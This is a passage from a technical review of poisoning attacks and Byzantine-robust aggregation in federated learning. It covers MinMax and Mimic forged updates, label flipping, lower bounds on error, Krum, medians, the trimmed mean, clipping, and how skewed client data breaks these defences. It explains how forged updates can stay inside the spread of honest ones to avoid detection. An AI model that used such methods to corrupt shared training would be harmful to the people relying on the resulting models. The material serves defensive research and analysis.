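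The MinMax attack makes a forged update as harmful as possible while keeping it closer to every honest update than the two most distant honest updates are to each other. This guarantees that the forged update lies within the spread of honest updates, a property Li and colleagues attribute to label flipping. More varied honest data increase the largest distance between honest updates, which gives the attacker more room. In the Mimic attack, the attacker copies one honest client's update, which gives that client too much influence and leaves the others underrepresented.

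To make malicious updates look honest, a model poisoner must know the honest updates, or at least estimate them from the data on compromised devices, and must control what each device sends. When clients hold skewed data, a label flipper's updates can be similarly hard to detect, even though the attacker hasn't seen any updates. This makes label flipping easier to carry out for an attacker with few resources, but it doesn't make it harder to stop than well-prepared model poisoning.

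### A shared limit on how much a defence can achieve

The imitation argument does not show how much worse model poisoning can be. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that, for a broad class of problems, the best achievable error is of the same order against both kinds of attack.

Suppose that at most $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, with $f < n/2$. Let $Q_i(w)$ be the loss of client $i$ for a model with parameters $w$, let $Q_H(w)$ be the average loss over the honest clients, and let $Q^*$ be the lowest value this average can take. If training produces the parameters $\hat w$, the error is $Q_H(\hat w) - Q^*$, the amount by which the model's average loss over honest clients exceeds the lowest possible.

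Two quantities determine the limit on this error. The first is the heterogeneity $\zeta$, which bounds the root-mean-square distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean. For every $w$,

$$\frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla Q_i(w) - \nabla Q_H(w) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients. The other is $\mu$, which comes from an assumption about the shape of the loss known as the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition:

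$$\lVert \nabla Q_H(w) \rVert^2 \ge 2\mu \, \bigl(Q_H(w) - Q^*\bigr)$$

Under this condition, the gradient is zero only where the loss is lowest, so training cannot get stuck at a worse point. A larger $\mu$ means a steeper slope for the same error. Farhadkhani and colleagues also assume that each client's gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move, and that gradients from single examples vary around the client's gradient with variance at most $\sigma^2$.

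They then prove two results. Against data poisoning, no training method in which clients send messages based on their gradients can guarantee an error of smaller order than

$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

A known method for defending against Byzantine clients, which can send anything, reaches an error of this same order, plus a term that shrinks as training continues. Each honest client sends a running average of its recent gradients (momentum), and the server takes a trimmed mean of what the clients send. The result requires $n$ to exceed $2f$ by at least a fixed fraction of $f$.

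A small example shows why no method can do better. Twenty clients want to agree on a number $w$. Client $i$ holds a number $x_i$ and has the loss $\tfrac{1}{4}(w - x_i)^2$, which satisfies the assumptions with $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Fifteen clients hold 0 and five hold 3.46, and the server knows only that up to five clients may be malicious and that $\zeta$ is at most 1. There are two possibilities:

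- The five clients with 3.46 are malicious. The best answer for the honest clients is 0.
- Five of the clients with 0 are malicious. The honest clients are then ten with 0 and five with 3.46, so their best answer is the average, 1.15.

The server receives the same messages either way. Its safest choice is the midpoint, 0.58, which leaves an error of about 0.083 in both cases. The malicious clients only held false data and otherwise followed the protocol. If honest clients could not differ this much, $\zeta$ would be smaller, and so would the unavoidable error.

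For these problems, a defence designed only for data poisoning could not improve the order of the guaranteed error over a defence against Byzantine clients. This is evidence against the claim that Byzantine defences are excessive when the real threat is poisoned data.

"Order" leaves out constant factors, though, and they are large here. For 20 clients with five malicious, $\zeta = 1$ and $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}$, as in the example, Farhadkhani and colleagues guarantee an error of at most 40.5 against Byzantine clients after long training, nearly 500 times the unavoidable 0.083. The two attacks could therefore still differ greatly in practice. The required number of rounds also matches only when $L/\mu$ is bounded by a constant, although Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that their upper limit on the number of rounds is the right one in general.

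Their definition of data poisoning is also broader than label flipping. In their theorem, a malicious client can replace its dataset with any other, including the features, and in their example the false data are numbers without labels. A label flipper changes only the labels, which limits its gradient in softmax regression, so the theorem does not prove that flipped labels can reach the common limit.

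Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider corrupted examples scattered among all clients. If $b$ of each client's $m$ examples are corrupt, the best achievable error gains a second term of order $b\sigma^2/(m\mu)$, which does not contain $\zeta$. When clients differ greatly, malicious corruption of all the data of 5% of clients is therefore more harmful than labelling mistakes in 5% of every client's data.

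### The harm at production scale

The theorem concerns guarantees against the worst attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead simulated large cross-device federations with the small malicious shares they consider realistic. They used FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round and took a plain average. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies:

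| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

On these figures, model poisoning did more harm on every dataset with a tenth of the clients. However, the paper's figures for FEMNIST are inconsistent. Its results section gives a starting accuracy of 82.3% and a loss of about two points from model poisoning and five from data poisoning, which reverses the order. The FEMNIST results therefore don't establish which attack does more harm at these shares.

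The other two datasets have too few clients for a malicious share of 0.01%, which is 3.4 clients out of 34,000 but only half a client out of 5,000 and a tenth of a client out of 1,000. The smaller simulations can only approximate this share, for example by letting a malicious client appear less often.

Random client selection explains much of the resistance to both attacks. On FEMNIST, the server selects 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 selections. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, about 25 of those selections pick an attacker, and if 0.01% are, two or three do, so most rounds have no attacker.

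The measure of harm also favours the defender, because Shejwalkar and colleagues record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. If a forged update ruins the model in round 400, the reported result is still the best accuracy from an earlier round. This suits a server that tests each round's model and keeps the best one, but it understates the harm to a server that uses the last one.

Their data poisoners, however, had an unrealistic amount of data. The attacker pooled the examples of all its clients, added noise to create more, and flipped the labels. Each malicious client trained on 20,000 examples for FEMNIST and Purchase or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Honest clients held an average of about 20 for FEMNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the honest average a realistic maximum. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, they found negligible harm when up to 1% of clients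 were malicious, even if each malicious client had 1,000 times the honest average.

They therefore recommend limiting how much data each client can use. This takes little computation, but the server cannot see how much data a client holds, so the training software on the device has to enforce the limit. That should work against an attacker who can change only the data, but a model poisoner controls the device's output and can ignore the limit.

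The server can, however, use norm-bounding, which shortens any update above a set length before averaging, so that a model poisoner cannot overwhelm the average with a huge update. With this defence and at most 1% of clients malicious, every attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested, whether on data or on updates, reduced accuracy by less than one point. Model poisoning thus does the most damage when there is no defence, but a simple defence removes most of its advantage when so few clients are malicious.

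### Protecting a single class

All of these attacks were untargeted and were judged by overall accuracy. If all classes were equally common, losing one completely would lower overall accuracy by at most 1.6 points on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes, and one point on Purchase. An attack that lowers accuracy by less than one point could therefore still severely damage a single class. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that although untargeted label flipping has little effect, flipped labels can plant a backdoor (a hidden error on a chosen kind of input) in federations with advanced defences.

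The theorem has the same limitation, which Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge by leaving targeted attacks to future work. Suppose the source class makes up a tenth of the honest data and an attack raises the average loss by 0.2. If the whole increase falls on the source class, the average loss on that class rises by 2.0. For an example with a cross-entropy loss of 0.1, an increase of that size would lower the probability of the correct label from 90% to 12%.

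Neither result shows that label flipping is harder to stop than a forged attack on the same class, since a forger can still send the label flipper's update or a more effective one. Label flipping is harder to stop only when compared with a typical, crude forgery. Zhang and colleagues observe that model poisoning is mostly untargeted, so a successful attack lowers overall accuracy, which the server is likely to check. Flipping one class barely lowers overall accuracy and, on skewed data, produces an update that can pass for an honest client's. This makes label flipping harder to notice, but it is not harder to stop in the worst case and, on most of the evidence, is not more damaging.

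## Robust aggregation rules and what they guarantee

When the server averages $n$ updates, one malicious client that knows the other updates can set the result to any value $U$ by sending $nU$ minus their sum. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the same holds for any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights. Robust aggregation rules therefore limit the influence of any update far from the others. In the definitions below, the server receives the updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, at most $f$ of which come from malicious clients, and $\delta = f/n$.

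### Krum and Multi-Krum

To find the update closest to its neighbours, Krum gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates, a set written $N_i$:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Krum selects the update with the lowest score and breaks ties by choosing the client with the lowest number. With 20 clients and $f = 5$, each score covers 13 neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires $n > 2f + 2$, so with 20 clients it allows at most eight malicious ones. The variant in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) counts one more neighbour.

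The score leaves out the farthest updates because two malicious clients could otherwise cooperate to defeat it. One would send a very distant update, which drags the average of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other would send that average. The average has the smallest sum of squared distances to all the updates of any point, so the server would select the second client's update.

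Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest, whereas Multi-Krum averages $m$ updates. In the original version, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside and repeats this on the remaining updates, as long as $n - m > 2f + 2$. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler version in which the server computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, where $m$ can be as large as $n - f$.

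### Medians and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle of the $n$ values the clients sent. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but it drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n - 2f$.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

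$$\arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - v \rVert$$

The distances are not squared, so each update pulls the result towards itself with the same strength, however far away it is. An attacker gains almost nothing by moving its update from a distance of 100 to 1,000.

FABA, which Peng and colleagues also study, repeatedly removes the update farthest from the current average and recomputes the average until it has removed $f$ updates.

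### Clipping

Norm bounding scales every update longer than a threshold $\tau$ down to that length before averaging. Centred clipping applies the same idea to distances from a reference point $v$, such as the previous round's result:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\, \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

The server can repeat this step, each time starting from the new point. With $v = 0$, a single step is the same as norm bounding.

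In the theory for centred clipping, the radius $\tau$ depends on quantities that the server does not know. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) sets $\tau^2$ to $(1-\delta)/\delta$ times the sum of the squared distance from $v$ to the honest mean and the mean squared distance of the honest updates from that mean. In practice, the server has to estimate these quantities.

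| Rule | What the server must know or choose |
|---|---|
| Krum | $f$ |
| Multi-Krum | $f$ and $m$ |
| Trimmed mean, FABA | $f$ |
| Coordinate-wise median, geometric median | Nothing, but malicious clients must be a minority |
| Centred clipping | A starting point and a radius |
| Norm bounding | A length threshold |

*Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) draws the same contrast between the trimmed mean and the two medians. If the server sets $f$ too low, forged values can remain after trimming, and if it sets $f$ too high, it discards more honest values than necessary. Unlike FLTrust, none of these rules needs clean data on the server.

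### An example with one forged update

Suppose five clients send updates with two parameters each. Clients A to D are honest, and their updates average (1.05, 2.0). Client E wants the plain average of all five updates to be (−1, −2), nearly the opposite of the honest average, so it sends five times that vector, minus the sum of the honest updates. The server sets $f = 1$, so each Krum score uses the distances to an update's two nearest neighbours.

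| Client | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.1, 2.0) | 0.05 (C), 0.10 (B) | 0.15 |
| B | (1.0, 1.7) | 0.10 (A), 0.13 (C) | 0.23 |
| C | (1.3, 1.9) | 0.05 (A), 0.13 (B) | 0.18 |
| D | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.25 (A), 0.50 (C) | 0.75 |
| E (forged) | (−9.2, −18) | 492 (B), 506 (A) | 998 |

Krum selects A. The first parameter's values, in order, are −9.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the median is 1.0. The second parameter's values are −18, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.4, so the median is 1.9. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values in each list and averages the other three.

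| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (−1, −2) | 4.49 |
| Krum | (1.1, 2.0) | 0.05 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.0, 1.9) | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.97, 1.87) | 0.16 |
| Geometric median | (1.07, 1.90) | 0.10 |
| Centred clipping, one step from (1, 2) with radius 0.63 | (0.98, 1.89) | 0.13 |
| Norm bounding with threshold 3 | (0.57, 1.07) | 1.05 |

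Plain averaging returns the vector the forger intended, while most of the robust rules return one close to the honest mean. Norm bounding gives roughly the direction of the honest mean but half its length, because one client in five still submits a vector of length 3 pointing the other way. The newer version of Multi-Krum, with $m = 4$, would average A to D and return the honest mean exactly.

Client E's very low values still shift the median and the trimmed mean slightly downwards. The trimmed mean discards E's values, but it also drops the highest honest value in each list without dropping a low honest value to balance it.

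### The common guarantee

Let $H$ be the set of honest clients and $\bar x$ the mean of their updates. Peng and colleagues call a rule ρ-robust if, whatever the malicious clients send,

$$\lVert \text{output} - \bar x \rVert \le \rho \cdot \max_{i \in H} \lVert x_i - \bar x \rVert$$

In the example, D is the honest client farthest from the honest mean, at a distance of 0.47. The trimmed mean's error is 0.16, about a third of that distance. Plain averaging has no finite ρ because a forger can make its error arbitrarily large. Norm bounding with a fixed threshold has no finite ρ either, because when all honest updates are identical, the right-hand side is zero and the output must equal them exactly, but a shortened forged update still moves the average.

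No rule can satisfy this guarantee when half or more of the clients are malicious. Suppose ten clients send 0 and ten send 1. If the clients that sent 0 are the honest ones, they agree perfectly, so the output must be 0. If the clients that sent 1 are the honest ones, the output must be 1. The server receives the same twenty numbers in both cases, so it can't return the correct output in both.

With a smaller malicious share, a similar argument sets a minimum for ρ. Let a fraction $1-\delta$ of the clients send 0 and a fraction $\delta$ send 1. The malicious clients may be exactly those that sent 1. The honest updates are then identical, so the output must be 0. But the malicious clients may also be among those that sent 0. In that case, the honest clients consist of a fraction $\delta$ of all clients with the value 1 and a fraction $1 - 2\delta$ with the value 0, and their mean is $\delta/(1-\delta)$.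 The server still outputs 0, so this is also its error. The honest 1s lie $(1-2\delta)/(1-\delta)$ from the mean and the honest 0s lie $\delta/(1-\delta)$ from it. Dividing the error by the larger of these distances gives

$$\rho \ge \min\left\{ \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta},\ 1 \right\}$$

The minimum is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for δ = 0.1 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for δ = 0.25. For δ = 0.4 the fraction is 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the minimum is capped at 1. The cap applies once more than a third of the clients are malicious, because the honest 0s are then farther from the mean than the honest 1s.

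### How close the actual rules come

Many papers instead bound the squared error by κ times the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. Since a mean of squares is never larger than the largest square, a rule with this guarantee is also ρ-robust with $\rho = \sqrt{\kappa}$. The table uses this to convert κ to ρ for the trimmed mean and the two medians, with values from Wang and colleagues, and for Krum, with the value from Bareilles and colleagues. The row for centred clipping uses Peng and colleagues' result for a single step, $\rho = \sqrt{24\delta}$.

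| Rule | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.92 | 2.12 | 6.00 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 2.25 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Krum | 2.56 | 2.96 | 4.18 |
| Centred clipping | 1.55 | 2.45 | 3.10 |

These are proven upper bounds, and the rules may do better. At δ = 0.25, every bound allows the output to lie more than twice as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest update. The bounds for centred clipping also assume that the radius is based on the honest updates and that the starting point is no farther from the honest mean than the farthest honest update.

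Bareilles and colleagues proved the first guarantee for Multi-Krum in 2026. With 20 clients, five of them malicious, their bounds on the best possible κ are 2 and 5.8 for Multi-Krum when it averages $m = 15$ updates, and 1.5 and 8.7 for Krum. The experiments they cite favour Multi-Krum, but the two ranges overlap, so the proofs don't show which rule is better in the worst case.

### What the guarantee leaves open

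A rule can meet the guarantee and still keep every malicious update. Bareilles and colleagues construct such a case for Multi-Krum. In a version with 20 clients, five honest clients send −1, ten honest clients send 0, and five malicious clients send 0.99. The honest mean is −0.33. For both the −1s and the 0.99s, the nearest updates outside their own group are the ten 0s, but the 0.99s are slightly closer to them. Multi-Krum with $m = 15$ therefore discards the five honest −1s, keeps all the malicious updates, and outputs +0.33. The result has the wrong sign, yet its error of 0.66 is no larger than the distance from the honest mean to the farthest honest update, 0.67.

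The guarantee thus allows an error that grows with the spread of the honest updates, from almost none when they are nearly identical to a large one when they are far apart, as on skewed data.

The guarantees also depend on the share of malicious clients among those selected in each round. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) point out in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that a random selection can have a malicious majority even when most clients are honest. If ten of the 50 clients in Tolpegin and colleagues' set-up were malicious, they would form a majority of the five selected in about 5% of rounds, or roughly ten out of 200, and no rule in this section gives any guarantee for those rounds. Otsuka and colleagues propose that the server keep each client's latest message and, in every round, aggregate the stored messages from absent clients together with the new ones.

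### Why clients send momentum

A client usually computes its gradient on a small random batch, so even honest clients with identical data distributions send slightly different updates. This noise makes small malicious shifts hard to detect, and the shift in the "A Little Is Enough" attack is too small for a robust rule to filter out in a single round. Over many rounds, the noise partly cancels because its direction varies, while the attacker's shift accumulates because its direction stays the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per round and the attacker adds 0.25, then after 100 rounds the total noise has a standard deviation of about 10 and the attacker's total shift is 25.

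The remedy is local momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_t = (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1} + \alpha\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the new gradient and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, which Peng and colleagues set to 0.1 in their experiments. If the noise is independent from round to round, its standard deviation in $m_t$ settles at $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$ times the original, or 0.23 times for α = 0.1. A shift of 0.25, which was a quarter of a standard deviation, is now slightly more than one, so the attacker has to make its shift about four times smaller to stay as well hidden. A label flipper that follows the protocol also sends momentum, so the noise in its messages shrinks too, while the constant effect of its false labels remains.

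Less noise also makes it easier to meet the condition for Krum's original guarantee. For 20 clients with five malicious, Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires the true gradient to be more than 11.6 times as long as the typical noise in a client's gradient. This condition fails near the end of training, when the true gradient approaches zero. Larger batches help, but reducing the noise tenfold takes batches a hundred times as large. Momentum reduces the noise by reusing gradients that the client has already computed, but these come from older versions of the model. With α = 0.1, a gradient from ten rounds ago has 35% of the weight of the newest.

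In Peng and colleagues' analysis, the error that remains after long training without momentum is of order $\rho^2(\sigma^2 + \xi^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise and $\xi$ is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean of the honest clients' gradients. With momentum and a suitably small step size, the $\sigma^2$ term fades as training continues, leaving an error of order $\rho^2 \xi^2$. Averaging over time cannot reduce $\xi$, because a client that holds mostly 8s sends gradients shaped by 8s in every round.

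## How uneven data makes robust aggregation fail

Skewed data can make a robust aggregation rule fail in two ways. The rule can discard honest clients' updates because their data are unusual, so the global model never properly learns the classes that are held mostly by those clients. It can also keep label flippers' updates, so the model learns their false labels.

These failures affect different metrics. Discarding honest clients lowers accuracy on classes that nobody attacked, and it can happen even when there is no attacker. Keeping clients that flip labels raises the attack success rate. Overall accuracy does not separate the two effects.

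### Why honest clients become outliers

A client's gradient is roughly a weighted average of one gradient per class, as Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, point out:

$$g_i \approx \sum_{c} \pi_{i,c}\, \mu_c$$

Here $\pi_{i,c}$ is the share of class $c$ in client $i$'s data, and $\mu_c$ is the average gradient of that class over all the honest data. Under pure label skew, honest clients differ almost only in these shares, but that is enough to make their updates point in very different directions. When Erbani and colleagues trained a small network on measurements of three iris species, the gradients of two species often formed an angle of more than 90 degrees, and some were nearly opposite.

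A robust rule can remove most of a class's influence even if everyone is honest. Suppose 20 honest clients form four groups of five, each group draws 90% of its data from two favoured digits, and only one group favours the 9. In that group 9s make up 45% of the data, and in the other three groups 1.25%. Examples labelled 9 pull the output row for class 9 towards their features in proportion to these shares. Ignoring the other terms of the gradient, the rules produce these pulls:

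| Rule | Pull towards class 9 |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.122 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.0125 |
| Trimmed mean with $f = 5$ | 0.0125 |

The trimmed mean drops the five largest values, which come from the five clients that favour the 9. The trimmed mean and the median each keep about a tenth of the pull that plain averaging gives. If the favoured digits made up 80% of the data, both methods would keep about a fifth.

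Krum selects a single client. Of the 13 neighbours that count towards a client's score, only four can come from its own group. The other nine come from other groups, so Krum tends to select a client from the group closest to the rest, and may never select one from a group whose updates lie far away.

Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, that many robust rules assume honest updates lie close together, but under severe skew some honest updates already look like outliers. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) write in *PRODIGY* that strong skew can resemble an attack and degrade the model even without malicious clients.

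### Two worlds the server cannot tell apart

The opposite error, keeping flippers, comes from the same source. Suppose ten clients each send one number. Eight send 0 and two send 1, and the server knows that at most two clients are malicious. There are two possible worlds:

- In world A, everyone is honest, and the two clients that sent 1 hold a rare class. The correct result is the mean of all ten numbers, 0.2.
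- In world B, the two clients that sent 1 flipped their labels. The correct result is the mean of the eight honest numbers, 0.

The median is 0. The trimmed mean drops both 1s and two of the 0s, so it is also 0. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. Every 0 scores 0 and every 1 scores 5, so Krum selects a 0.

| Rule | Output | Error in world A | Error in world B |
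|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Plain averaging | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Best compromise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The server receives the same ten numbers in both worlds, so any rule that uses only the updates returns the same output $r$ in both. The errors are $|r - 0.2|$ and $|r|$, which add up to at least 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more. The same limit applies on average to rules that draw random numbers.

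Which rule is better depends on how likely each world is. If world B has probability $q$, the expected error is $0.2q$ for plain averaging and $0.2(1-q)$ for the three robust rules. The robust rules are better only if $q$ is above one half, that is, if two unusual clients are more likely to be flippers than honest holders of a rare class. The updates contain no information about this probability, and more rounds do not help if the same clients keep sending the same numbers.

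Real updates have many parameters, so a flipper's update rarely matches an honest one exactly. The example gives a limit for cases where the rule cannot distinguish flippers from honest holders of a rare class, which can happen even when their updates differ. Krum, for instance, uses only distances between whole updates, so it cannot distinguish two updates that are equally far from all the others.

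### How the unavoidable error grows with the skew

If the two unusual clients send a number $s$ instead of 1, every error in the table is multiplied by $s$, and so is the spread of the honest updates. In world A, the honest updates' root-mean-square distance from their mean is $0.4s$, and the error that no rule can avoid is $0.1s$, a quarter of that distance. Doubling the differences between honest clients therefore doubles this error.

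A third possibility, world C, slightly raises the minimum error. In this world, the malicious clients are two of those that sent 0, so the eight honest clients have a mean of $0.25s$. The server cannot tell this world from world B either, so its error must be at least $0.125s$ in at least one of the two. Worlds B and C also set the minimum for ρ, which is one third at a malicious share of 0.2.

The limit of Farhadkhani and colleagues applies to the final model's loss and grows with the square of the heterogeneity, as $\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$. Erbani and colleagues measured the mean squared distance between honest gradients and their mean, which corresponds to $\zeta^2$, in training runs with 17 clients. They created label skew with a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller α means more skew. The table gives the measured values for robust rules with two malicious clients, averaged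 over training.

| Dataset | α = 3 | α = 1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.81 | 5.06 | 8.56 |
| Purchase100 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 2.14 |

From the mildest to the strongest skew, the measured value rises almost fivefold on CIFAR-10 and about fifteenfold on Purchase100, a version of the shopping records with 100 classes. If everything else in the formula stayed the same, the unavoidable error would rise by the same factors. This is only a rough guide, because nobody has shown that the theorem's assumptions hold for these networks, and because Erbani and colleagues measured the gradients on models that the attacks had affected.

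### A baseline measurement on MNIST

In Li and colleagues' MNIST experiment, five of 20 clients relabelled their 5s as 8s. The skewed version divided the clients into four groups, one of which consisted of the attackers, and drew 90% of each client's data from its group's favoured digits. All clients trained a small network with a dense layer and a softmax output for 100 rounds.

| Defence | Overall, IID | Overall, skewed | Digit 5, skewed | Digit 8, skewed | Digit 9, skewed |
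|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 84.4% | 65.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 85.2% | 65.7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 84.5% | 67.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| FLTrust | 84.3% | 72.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

On IID data, all four defences came within a point of the 84.5% that plain averaging reached without an attack. On skewed data they lost between 12 and 20 points. (In their text, Li and colleagues give 24% as the trimmed mean's accuracy on the digit 5, but in their table that figure belongs to the digit 8.)

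They conclude that these methods can neither combine information from differing clients nor stop label flipping when data are skewed. The per-digit accuracies support the first claim much better than the second.

### What the zeros on 8 and 9 reveal

Nobody relabelled any 8s or 9s, but Krum and the median still ended with 0% accuracy on both digits, and the other two defences each ended with 0% on one. Accuracy on seven other digits stayed at 78% or more under every defence.

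These two digits account for most of the lost accuracy. The next table divides the loss between the attacked digit and the two others, treating all ten digits as equally common in the test set.

| Defence | Points lost on digit 5 | Points lost on digits 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.6 | 16.1 |
| Median | 5.8 | 17.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.7 | 14.0 |
| FLTrust | 5.3 | 9.7 |

Even if the attack caused the entire loss on the digit 5, it would explain only about a quarter to a third of the damage. The rest fits the first kind of failure, in which the rule discards or outvotes honest clients that hold most of a class. Li and colleagues similarly argue that Krum underweights some classes because a single client's update mostly reflects the classes that client has most of, and that trimming may remove honest values instead of the small distortions that label flipping causes.

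The zero accuracy on the digit 8 is especially informative because 8 is the target class. Successful flipping should make the model predict 8 more often, but under Krum, the median and FLTrust the model recognised none of the real 8s. It seems unlikely that such a model learned to classify most 5s as 8s, but it is possible, since training on relabelled 5s makes the output row for 8 respond to the shape of a 5. The attack success rate would settle the question, but Li and colleagues report only accuracies.

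The three digits whose accuracy collapsed were also the three that plain averaging classified worst on IID data without an attack, at 60% for 5, 79% for 8 and 82% for 9. The model can probably learn easy digits from the few examples that every client holds, but harder digits only with updates from the clients that hold many examples of them.

At a milder skew of 0.8, accuracy on the attacked digit partly recovered, to 38% under the median and 34% under the trimmed mean. But accuracy on the digit 9, which was not attacked, was still 0% under both rules, and the median also had 0% accuracy on the digit 8, which was not attacked either.

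A comparison on Fashion-MNIST also suggests that flipped labels were not the main cause of the losses, because accuracy under Krum and the median was higher when the attackers relabelled two classes than when they relabelled one. At a skew of 0.9, relabelling the second class raised overall accuracy from 65.1% to 72.7% under Krum and from 56.4% to 62.6% under the median. Under the trimmed mean and FLTrust, it lowered accuracy by one or two points.

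Li and colleagues recorded the weight FLTrust gave to each group of clients, which shows directly that it did not fully exclude the label flippers. On skewed data, each attacker's weight fell during training but was still 2% in round 100, so the five attackers together had 10%. Plain averaging would have given them 25%. FLTrust also gave the three honest groups unequal weights. An honest client with few classes can have little influence throughout training because its update differs from the server's. There is no similar record of whose updates the server used with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean.

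### The missing controls

To separate the effect of skew from that of the attack, an experiment has to include each with and without the other. Li and colleagues ran three of the four combinations, and one of them only with plain averaging:

| | IID data | Skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Plain averaging | No run |
| Five clients flip 5 to 8 | Four defences | Four defences |

Without an attack-free run on skewed data, we cannot tell how much of the zero on the digit 5 comes from the attack. The model might have failed on the 5 anyway, as it did on the 9. Training was also short. Plain averaging on IID data had reached only 84.5% after 100 rounds, which is low for MNIST, and McMahan and colleagues found that skewed data slow training down. The model may have learned some of the digits with zeros if training had continued.

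Li and colleagues also left out plain averaging on skewed data, saying it was not designed for such data, although McMahan and colleagues tested it on skewed data when they introduced it. Plain averaging would be the most informative comparison here because it discards no clients. If it had kept the digits 8 and 9 under the same attack, the robust rules would clearly be the cause of their loss; otherwise, the cause would be the skew or the short training.

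The choice of attackers creates a further problem. The five attackers were the only clients with their distribution of digits, so no honest client had similar data. Two consequences follow:

- Even a perfect defence would pay a price, because excluding the attackers also removes a quarter of the data, including most examples of their favoured digits.
- A rule that excludes the group merely because its data are unusual looks as if it had detected the attack.

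The experiment contains only world B, so it cannot show whether a defence would wrongly exclude five honest clients with the same unusual data. A better test would place one or two attackers in each group, so that every attacker shares a group with honest clients that have similar data.

Another of their tests gives weak evidence that this matters. They varied the number of attackers on Fashion-MNIST at a skew of 0.8 and measured accuracy on the attacked class. Plain averaging reached 66% on that class with IID data and no attack.

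| Attackers out of 20 | Krum | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.7% | 53.9% | 36.6% |
| 5 | 0% | 34.5% | 23.4% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0% | 23.9% |

The paper doesn't report which clients attacked in this test. If the attackers again came first from the same group, three attackers would leave two honest clients with similar data, and five would leave none. That could explain Krum's sudden drop from 54% to zero, but more attackers also do more harm by themselves.

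### Benchmarks that separate skew from attack

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes the missing attack-free runs. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, each with IID data and with Dirichlet-skewed data (α = 0.5). The results below are averages over all the defences in the benchmark, for training in which clients send the gradient from a single local step.

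| Measure | MNIST, IID | MNIST, skewed | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 96.9% | 93.7% | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with label flipping | 94.4% | 91.1% | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Attack success rate | 21.1% | 39.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |

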